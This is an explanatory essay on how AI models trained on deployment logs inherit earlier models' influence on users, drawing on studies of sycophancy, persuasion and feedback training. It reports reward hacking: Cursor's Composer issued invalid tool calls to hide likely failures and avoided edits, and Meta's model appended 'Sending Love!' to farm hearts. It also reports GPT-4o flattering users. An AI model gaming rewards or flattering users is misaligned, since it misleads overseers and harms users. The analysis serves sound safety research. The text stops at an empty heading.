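# How new AI models inherit their predecessors' influence on users through deployment data

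## What is training on deployment data, and what could it pass on?

Companies that run AI chatbots record how people use them and train later models partly on those records. The records, called deployment data or the log, include what users asked, what the model replied and how the users reacted. Search engines and recommender systems have learned from their users' clicks for many years. Chatbot developers started doing this later, and their logs contain whole conversations.

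Every log comes from people using one particular model, the predecessor. Users could react only to what that model showed them, and it may also have changed what they like or driven some of them away. A later model that learns from the log, the successor, can therefore pick up tendencies from the predecessor that no developer chose. Inherited influence is the difference in a successor's behaviour caused by its predecessor's effect on the log or the users. It could be trivial if each new model learns mostly from other data, or it could compound if each model's log influences the next model.

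### How companies train a chat model

Given some text, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Training starts with enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Since "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible, the model picks among them with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. A chat model has many possible replies to any question, some more likely than others, and each user sees one of them, chosen at random according to those probabilities.

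At this stage the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then shape how it answers through post-training. They begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect good replies and train the model to imitate them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company uses ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", so developers can deliberately train a new model on an earlier model's text.

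Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own replies to a set of prompts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-rated replies more likely and low-rated ones less likely. People cannot rate millions of replies by hand, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will approve of. In a common design, annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each reply a score *r*. The gap between the scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

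P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Developers then train the chat model to produce high-scoring answers, so it learns the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI combines several reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The developer chooses how much weight to give user reactions.

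### What one log entry contains

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) represents a logged session as the user's query *q*, the model's reply *y*, and everything that followed, *F*. *F* may contain a correction or a change of subject, or it may be empty, because many people read a reply and leave. This makes chat logs less informative than a search engine's logs, where a click picks out one result from a page. A chatbot user reacts to a long reply as a whole, if at all.

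Companies store more than these three items. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a Claude user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company keeps the entire conversation for up to five years, along with any custom styles or preferences. For its commercial products, Anthropic also keeps the model settings. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, along with related data such as language, device type, location and feedback, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

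Some reactions are explicit, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a written complaint. Others are implicit, such as continuing the conversation, asking the same thing again or coming back the next day. Explicit reactions are rare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found that roughly 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction.

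An entry in the deployment data leaves out the other replies the model might have given to the same query and how the user would have reacted to them. The model also helped write the conversation that the entry starts from, so by the tenth turn, the user's query depends on the model's nine earlier replies.

### What companies do with the log

The most direct use of deployment data is to find replies that users responded well to and train the successor to produce more like them. Meta has done this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind those characters, each built partly on conversations with earlier versions. After each release, the team filtered the logged conversations, thinned out near-duplicates and capped each character's share of the sample at 3%.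 They trained one small model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and another to predict a thumbs-up. They used both predictions to help select replies for imitation through rejection sampling, in which developers generate several candidate replies to a prompt and keep the one that scores best.

Meta's team rebuilt this collection from recent traffic for every new model because of the gap between off-policy learning, where the data come from a different model, and on-policy learning, where they come from the model being trained. Old logs record how people responded to a model that no longer exists. Using recent logs narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

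Developers can also use reactions to train a reward model. Han and colleagues labelled a million Meta AI replies by whether the user had left a Love reaction. Each example contained up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the reply and a yes-or-no label. A random million would have contained only about a thousand Love reactions, so they raised the share of replies with one to 10%. The resulting model estimates the probability that a reply will get a Love reaction, and reinforcement learning can then train a chat model to give replies with high estimates. Unlike in the paired comparisons above, each label covers a single reply that a model gave, with no other reply to the same prompt for comparison, and this difference matters for inherited influence. The reward model also inherits users' biases. Han and colleagues found that theirs gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because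 people seldom leave Love reactions when a chatbot refuses a request.

Paid reviewers offer a partial remedy, since they can mark down flattery that the user enjoyed. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (September 2026) reports, from leaked documents, that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies, work known internally as Project Lily. Reviewers check whether a reply answers the question and whether it is sycophantic, condescending or full of "AI-speak", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). The guidelines also forbid ChatGPT from claiming a human life, for example by giving opinions "as a chef". One reviewer complained that the rules change constantly and often conflict, which suggests that scores from different months may not measure quite the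 same thing.

Reviewers see no usernames, but Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that a summary of the user's stored memories can appear above the prompt, sometimes with what the person has used the chatbot for before. So the predecessor's earlier conversations with a user can influence how a reviewer judges its latest reply. Meta's annotators also worked from logged conversations, but Nie and colleagues had them rank alternative replies from other models and rewrite poor ones. This adds replies the user never saw, but they still follow from a conversation the user had with the predecessor.

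Finally, companies use people's reactions to help decide which candidate model to release. In an A/B test, the company assigns users at random to the current model or a new one and compares what they do. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day tests of eight new models. Seven beat the baseline on both of Meta's engagement measures, the best by 8.8% on what Meta calls breadth and 19.4% on depth. OpenAI also runs small A/B tests, and gave weight to one when it released the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days for excessive flattery. These tests select among models without changing them, and the selection depends on users who are already accustomed to the previous model.

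Developers can also use the log to screen candidate models before release. Han and colleagues used their reward model to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the later changes in Love reactions, and the team proposed blocking any release that would lower the score. Low scores from a reward model trained on one model's log could then block the release of its successors.

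### Whose conversations companies train on

The six largest US developers all appear to train on consumers' chats by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) bases this finding on 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them as they stood in May 2025. Amazon's written policies do not mention AI training, so the evidence there is a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Anthropic trained only on chats from users who had opted in, until it announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out. Meta offered no clear way to refuse. Developers usually don't train on business customers' data.

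More recent terms keep to this pattern. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, last updated in March 2026, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Temporary chats are exempt, and business and API customers are opted out by default. Anthropic now presents training as the user's choice, while King and colleagues class the same arrangement as training by default. Google trains on Gemini chats when the Keep Activity setting is on, according to a July 2026 copy of its privacy notice held by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The range of data is also widening. Google announced in the summer of 2026 that it would train by default on photos and other material people upload through Search, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*.

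Sending feedback can override a user's choice to opt out of training. Google reserves the right to train on a chat if the user sends feedback about it, even with Keep Activity off. Anthropic likewise says that it may train on conversations that users have rated, and lists this separately from the general setting. For people who have opted out, the conversations most likely to reach a training set are therefore the ones they gave feedback on. Most business users' conversations are also missing, so the log is an unrepresentative sample of how people use a model, regardless of how the model behaved.

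### Training on what users write next

Users rarely rate replies with a heart or a thumb, but they often write follow-up messages, and in many of these they explain what was wrong with the reply. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to learn from these messages, called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They started from WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. A language model classified 26.5% of the users' messages as renewed attempts at an earlier request with some feedback added ("Could you provide more details?"), and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, such attempts made up 83% of users' messages.

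One version of RLHI uses these complaints directly. A model rewrites the unsatisfactory reply based on what the user said, and training then raises the probability of the rewrite relative to the original. The other version covers requests that drew no complaint. A model summarises each user's tastes from past conversations in a short "persona" and writes 64 candidate replies to a request. A reward model that is given the persona scores the candidates, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a training pair.

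Both versions produced models that ten human judges usually preferred to the starting model, in 72.6% of comparisons for training on rewrites and 74.0% for training with personas. Most of the benefit depended on filtering. On an automated test of how users would rate the replies, training on rewrites added 23.4 points when a reward model had first removed bad examples, but only 2.5 points without that step. User complaints include jokes, contradictions and harmful requests, so a second model had to pick out the credible ones.

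Jin and colleagues were training Llama, Meta's model, and did not want it to copy ChatGPT, so they kept the users' messages but had Llama write new replies to replace ChatGPT's. The users, however, had been responding to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT tended to leave out statistics, users asked for them, and Llama learned to supply them. The collection contained no complaints about faults that Llama had but ChatGPT lacked.

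### Four routes from predecessor to successor

A small invented case shows how the influence could travel. Suppose people ask a model for advice: whether to quit a job, say, or whether an essay is ready to send. The predecessor answers agreeably 90% of the time, endorsing the plan, and candidly 10% of the time, pointing out its faults. Assume for now that chance alone decides which kind of reply a person gets. Users approve of 60% of the agreeable replies and 70% of the candid ones. Over 1,000 requests, the log looks like this:

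| Type of reply | Times given | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 900 | 540 | 60% |
| Candid | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Users prefer candid replies, but the log contains almost eight times as many approved agreeable replies as approved candid ones. What a successor model learns from the log depends on what its developers count.

One way the predecessor can influence the new model is by determining which replies users see. The log contains feedback only on those replies, so there is more evidence about the kinds the predecessor gave often. It has 900 reactions to agreeable replies but only 100 to candid ones. A third kind of reply, in which the model first asks what the person is hoping for, never appears, so nobody can tell from the log whether users would have preferred it. Statisticians call this distortion exposure bias. One standard correction, reweighting, counts reactions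 to rarely given replies more heavily.

Imitation passes on influence through the predecessor's text itself. If developers fine-tune the successor on approved replies, most of its examples will be agreeable ones because the predecessor wrote so many. The successor also picks up incidental habits, such as stock phrases, a certain length and a way of opening. Meta's annotators answered a standing question about whether a reply was "templated", meaning that it repeated a pattern found across many replies, which suggests how easily such habits build up. Imitation also makes the effect of feedback harder to isolate. Wang and colleagues point out that when a log comes from someone else's model, it is hard to tell whether a successor improved because it learned from users' reactions or because it absorbed the other model's abilities. Replacing the predecessor's text, as Jin and colleagues did, prevents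 imitation but leaves the users' side of the log as the predecessor shaped it.

User shift is a lasting change in people's tastes, beliefs or habits caused by using the model. After a year of mostly agreeable advice, some users may come to expect agreement and find candour rude, so that approval of candid replies falls from 70% to, say, 55%. The new figure would accurately reflect users' preferences, but the predecessor would have helped to form them. Jin and colleagues expect a mild version of this in their own data, because people who know that a model learns from their comments will probably comment more.

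The remaining route is a change in who keeps using the product. Users who wanted candid advice and kept getting agreement may leave. The next log then comes from the people the predecessor suited, even though nobody's tastes have changed. Han and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. Among new Meta AI users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts in their first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations could also arise because cheerful people both send more hearts and stay longer whatever the chatbot does, in which case the predecessor has not changed the mix of users. Meta's randomised tests of its AI characters are evidence that the chatbot does affect use, since changing the model changed how much people used the product. However, the tests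 do not establish which people left.

Several routes can operate at once, and their effects may conflict. The successor might copy the predecessor's agreeable phrasing while learning from irritated follow-up messages to be more candid. Inherited influence can also be useful, as when a successor avoids its predecessor's mistakes because users complained about them. Inherited influence is the difference between the actual successor and the one that the same training would have produced after a different predecessor. A company normally observes only the actual successor, so the effect is hard to measure, and estimating it depends heavily on experiments and statistical assumptions.

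### How inherited influence differs from model collapse

Inherited influence is easy to confuse with model collapse, the loss of quality or variety that can occur when models train on text written by models. Concern about collapse has grown as this practice has spread. OpenAI says it increasingly uses synthetic data, including material generated by its own models. Collapse results from errors in copying. Suppose 90% of the predecessor's replies are agreeable and the rest are candid, and a successor learns to give advice by imitating just 20 of them, drawn at random. The chance that all 20 are agreeable is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, and the successor would then have no example of candour to copy. Larger samples make such losses rarer, but unusual kinds of reply can still be lost. Once one has vanished from the training text, later models that learn only from one another's output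 cannot recover it.

Model collapse can happen without any users. Inherited influence can pass through users' reactions, even if the successor's training set contains no model-written text. A reward model trained on those reactions can steer a successor that writes all its own replies, and the successor may stay as fluent and varied as any other model while sharing its predecessor's leanings. Keeping plenty of human-made data in the mix, the obvious protection against collapse, therefore gives less protection here. The hearts, complaints and second-week visits in a log are already human data, and the predecessor influenced all of them.

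## Do AI models change the users whose feedback is collected?

User shift can pass on a predecessor's influence only if the model changes people, the change lasts until they next give feedback, and the feedback differs because of it. The invented advice case, in which a year of agreeable replies made users less receptive to candour, assumed all three. Experiments leave little doubt that AI models can change people's judgements. There is much less evidence on how long the changes last, and hardly any on how they affect later ratings.

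### What one session can change

A bias can pass from people to a machine and back to other people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and an image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. Another 50 people then answered with the classifier's input. On each trial, they saw its answer after giving their own and could then change theirs.

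The participants' first answers drifted toward "sad" as the session went on. They called 49.9% of the sets sad when working alone and 61.4% by the last block with the classifier. They answered before seeing the classifier's verdict on each set, so they can't simply have copied it. A comparison group that saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of them showed white men. After looking at these pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. The share hardly changed among participants who looked at abstract patterns instead.

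Chatbots can also change political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a UK policy from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Their agreement rose 12.9 points more than that of people who had chatted about something neutral. When elite competitive debaters did the persuading, the effect was 8.3 points. The researchers had prompted the model to persuade, so 12.9 points probably overstates the effect of ordinary use. But models can influence opinions without such a prompt. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues and describes it as established that language models unintentionally influence the opinions of people who write with their help.

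The experiments closest to the advice case concern sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user or flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model randomly assigned to endorse or disapprove of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who got endorsement rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. This comparison had no neutral model, so the differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism.

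### What weeks of use can change

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral model, and found smaller effects. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic group's preference was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with real-world social contact, averaging 5.51 against the neutral group's 5.70.

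Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of one group would outscore a random member of the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Several other measures showed no detectable difference, including intellectual humility, time spent with other people and feeling understood by them. In another experiment with 1,099 people, participants did not blame the other person in a conflict more after a single sycophantic conversation than after a neutral conversation. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the disapproving model.

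In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of a chatbot by adjusting the internal activity of Meta's Llama model. The versions ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship with the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Afterwards, people who had used the warm versions were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, and more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, by 4.9 points. Their emotional and social health was no different.

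Talking to AI can also change where people turn for support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had asked for a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only if the conversations were personal.

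People may pick up a model's language as well as its opinions. An article in Communications of the ACM reports that phrases typical of chatbots, such as "sounds good" and "let me check and get back to you", are becoming more common in everyday conversation. This is weak evidence of influence, because people used both phrases long before chatbots existed. A convincing study would compare the speech of heavy and light chatbot users, or follow the same speakers for years. If users do adopt a model's phrasing, they will type it into their own messages, so a developer could delete every reply the predecessor wrote and still train the new model on its vocabulary.

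### How long the changes last

A model's effect on its users doesn't have to last long to reach the model's first successor. The model's log includes feedback from people who have already used it for weeks or months, so an effect that lasts from one conversation to the next will enter the log. The effect has to last longer to change how people rate the successor itself, and longer still to reach the model after that.

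Few experiments contacted participants again after they had finished using the AI. One that did, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), retained 47 people. The table shows when the main studies took their last measurement.

| Study | Contact with AI | Last measurement | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot | One session | During the session | Bias still growing |
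| Cheng and colleagues | One eight-turn chat | Straight after the chat | More certain of being right |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 chats in three weeks | End of the three weeks | Small shift towards AI advice |
| Shi and colleagues | Daily chats for 28 days | End of the 28 days | Shift towards AI after personal chats |
| Kirk and colleagues | Weekday chats for four weeks | End of the four weeks | More interest in AI companionship |
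| Kirk and colleagues | One chat | One month later | No detectable effect on that interest |
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Brief chats | 14 to 16 days later | Change in moral values remained |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chat about a policy | 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 of the 12.9 points left |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chat about a charity donation | About 4.5 months later | No detectable effect |

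The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. In the policy experiment, about 15% of the original change remained. If the effect shrank at a constant percentage rate, it halved every two to four months. The moral-values result appears more durable, but the interval was only two weeks and the sample only 47 people.

An AI can also affect people's confidence after they stop using it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped working with it. Telling people how well they were doing reduced the effect but did not remove it.

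In regular users, unlike participants in a one-off experiment, each conversation can renew an effect before it fades. Suppose that a month of using a slanted model moves a user's opinion by two points, and that a fifth of the accumulated change fades each month. The change will grow until the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, at ten points. If a successor without the slant then replaces the model, about half of the ten points will remain after three months. An influence that fades can therefore still be sizeable throughout a model's deployment and last into its successor's.

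These numbers are only an illustration, because no study in the table combines long use with a long follow-up. Kirk and colleagues came closest. One of their trials had four weeks of conversations, and another followed up with people a month after a single conversation. A single conversation with a warm model had no detectable effect a month later on people's interest in companionship or their belief that AI is conscious, whereas repeated conversations affected both. This suggests that repetition matters, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. It is also unknown how the repeated-use group felt a month after losing access.

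### Whether the changes reach users' ratings

A change in users can affect a successor model through their ratings only if it changes which replies they prefer. A reward model trained on comparisons depends only on the difference between two replies' scores, so it doesn't change if users become equally more generous to every reply.

Some effects of using chatbots may be much the same whichever chatbot people use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots were personalised using information about the user. Repeated use, rather than personalisation, caused most of the changes in how useful and competent people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it. A change that any chatbot would cause makes little difference to which replies users prefer. However, personalisation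 did affect people's attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers the most direct evidence on ratings, because participants rated their chatbot after every conversation. At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both and stayed stable.

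This contrasts with the advice case, where exposure to a style makes people favour it more. Training a successor on ratings from experienced users would push it less toward warmth than training it on first impressions. But interest in AI companionship rose among people who had used the warm versions. If people act on that interest, developers could draw opposite conclusions about warmth from the same users' ratings and return visits.

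The appeal of a sycophantic chatbot may fade more slowly than that of a warm one. Throughout Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people rated the sycophantic chatbot as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one. Their sense of being understood grew over time, and did so faster with the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that feelings of being understood declined over four weeks, especially with the warm versions. The two trials used different models and questions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. The difference may arise because people tire sooner of a chatbot that professes friendship than of one that agrees with them.

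A flattering reply can sway even users who distrust it. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people replies written by AI but told some of them that a person had written the text. Those who believed an AI had written the replies rated them lower and trusted them less, but the replies affected their judgement of who was in the right just as much. A low rating in the log therefore doesn't show that the reply had no effect on the user.

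High ratings for flattery aren't evidence that a model has changed its users either. Across the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones after a single exchange. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people briefly try all three styles of chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. None of these participants had first spent weeks with a sycophantic model supplied by the researchers. A successor could learn to flatter from tastes people already had, even if its predecessor had no effect on those tastes.

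It is getting harder to establish what users preferred before AI models influenced them. A third of the participants in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. Earlier models may already have affected the preferences that researchers measure in such people. Researchers can still compare two chatbots fairly by assigning participants at random, but this doesn't show what participants would have preferred if they had never used a chatbot.

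Changes in where people seek support could also affect average ratings. Shi and colleagues found that people rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen the AI. If using an AI makes people choose it more often, more of the log will come from people who wanted an AI, and they may rate the same reply higher than people who wanted a human.

### Influence that users would endorse

Some of the changes improve people's judgement. In a second task, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error on their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with an algorithm that overstated the percentage raised their estimates. The two effects were equally large relative to the spread of scores, but people reported being influenced much more by the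 accurate algorithm and were poor at noticing the biased algorithm's influence.

One way to separate the two kinds of influence is to ask whether people would stand by a change once they understood how it came about. Someone who learns from the predecessor how a medicine works will probably be glad they did, and will be better at spotting a successor's mistakes. Their feedback depends on which model they used, but it is also more informative. By contrast, participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", and people who misunderstood what a model was doing can hardly have endorsed its effect on them.

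Persuasion is harder to classify. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage over debaters to the amount of information it supplied. When they limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Users may be happy with the result if new and accurate facts changed their minds, but they may not be if they gave in because the AI made more claims than they had time to check.

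A single conversation can also have effects of both kinds. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether items were true or false, with and without an AI's help. The conversations reduced belief in false claims, but people's accuracy on new items without the AI declined steadily. Participants might welcome the corrected beliefs and regret the lost skill. The log would not distinguish the two effects, because it records a user's approval or complaint but not why the user's standards changed.

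### The experiment that is missing

None of the weeks-long trials moved people to a new model and measured how their earlier one affected their ratings of it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, each person rated only the version they had been using, so the falling scores for warmth could mean that people had come to prefer a more reserved chatbot, or just that they were bored with the one they had and would have welcomed a different warm one.

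A direct test would randomly assign new users to an agreeable or a candid model for several months, then give everyone the same successor. Each person would rate agreeable and candid replies to the same requests without knowing which model produced them. Suppose that users of the agreeable model approve of 60% of agreeable replies and 55% of candid ones, while users of the candid model approve of 60% of agreeable replies and 70% of candid ones. The first group favours agreement by 5 points and the second favours candour by 10, so the choice of predecessor has shifted relative preference by 15 points. This comparison removes any general tendency to rate generously and any liking for agreement that both groups already had. Repeating the ratings some months later would show how quickly the effect fades.

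The test would also need to track people who stop using their model. Paid trials keep most of their participants. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants completed the four weeks, and 84% of those given a chatbot by Ibrahim and colleagues finished all 12 sessions. Ordinary users, however, can leave whenever they like. If researchers surveyed only those who stayed, they would confuse a change in people's tastes with a change in who remained.

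The models in the test should differ about as much as two that a company might realistically release. Existing experiments exaggerate this difference. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second step to remove any leftover affirmation from the neutral chatbot's replies, and Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with outright disapproval. Two plausible predecessors would probably differ less and have smaller effects on each user. Small effects could still matter for training, because a reward model learns from many people at once, and a slight change that most of them share does not cancel out in a large log as individual quirks largely do.

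## What has happened when models were trained on user feedback?

Several developers have published results from training models on user feedback. Most of these cases show that feedback changed a model, but few test whether a different predecessor would have led to a different successor.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, staff responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

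The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Such data is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that the update had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a second reward can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores a candid reply two points above a flattering one, while the signal from users' thumbs ratings scores the flattering reply three points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores one point higher overall (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). At 50%, the flattering reply scores half a point higher. The two replies tie at 40%, so near that weight a small change can switch which reply training favours.

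The update also included changes to memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. It published no results for the thumbs signal alone, so outsiders can't tell how much users' reactions contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. Users' reactions influenced both the training and the decision to release. If people gave a thumbs-up to flattery during training, they would probably like it in the A/B test too, so the test was a poor check on the training reward.

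The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data must have come from people using earlier models, so exposure bias could have contributed. But the episode can be explained without it, because people tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots even the first time they use one. Ratings of another company's chatbot might therefore have pushed GPT-4o in the same direction.

OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help reduce replies that please people only for a moment. It could also strengthen inheritance by giving more influence to long-term users, who are the people the predecessor suited and had the most time to change.

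### Changing only the weight on user reactions

Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model, changing only the weight on the reward model that predicts Love reactions. They set this weight to 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

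Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its average helpfulness score fell more at the higher weight, while its safety score fell by a similar amount at both. Since nothing else differed between the versions, this is strong evidence that training on user reactions changes a model's behavior, and that a higher weight changes it more.

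When the team pushed too hard for Love reactions, the model also began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate hearts with farewells. That association came from a predecessor's log, but people say goodbye to most chatbots, so another predecessor's log would probably have contained it too.

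A reward model is less reliable for replies unlike those it learned from. Nie and colleagues encountered this problem with the twelfth version of Meta's AI characters. Their reward model rated the new version's replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, whereas successful versions had typically reached 50 to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, the rate was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, engagement breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors. It now aims for a rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

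Meta's 15 versions are one of the longest published series of models that learned from their predecessors' logs. Training starts from the public Llama 3.1 model rather than from the previous version of the characters, so one version can affect the next through logged conversations, candidate replies, reward models and users, but not through its weights. This makes the series a good place to look for inherited influence, but the A/B tests don't measure it because they compare each new version with the one before. Measuring it would require comparing two versions built the same way from different predecessors' logs.

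### Retraining every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its coding model, Composer, from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It uses these rewards to adjust the model, runs tests to catch any decline, and releases the new version.

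A/B tests of Composer 1.5 showed modest gains. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without margins of error. Edit retention is a more demanding measure than a thumbs-up, since a programmer who likes an edit will still remove it if it breaks the program.

Composer nevertheless learned to exploit its rewards in two ways. To read a file or run a command, it must issue a correctly formatted tool call. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Its rate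 of editing fell until Cursor changed the reward.

The broken calls show that a model can affect what its own log contains. They affected which attempts Cursor counted, so Composer's failures on hard tasks were disappearing from the data. A developer who trained a separate successor on the remaining examples would have overestimated how well Composer handled those tasks.

Such short cycles keep the data almost entirely on-policy, so Cursor largely avoids training on reactions to an outdated model. A new version could still inherit its predecessors' influence, because it starts from the previous version's weights and its users have already worked with earlier versions. Five hours is too short for people's habits to change much, but small changes could add up over hundreds of cycles. An A/B test between two recent versions would not detect these changes, because both groups would have the same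 history of using earlier versions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's attempts to exploit rewards are more likely to be caught in live training than in a simulation. Real users have work to do and will notice when the model isn't helping, so each exploit helps developers find a problem. The argument is persuasive for code, which people can run, but weaker where users can't check the result or are happy with a bad one.

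### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

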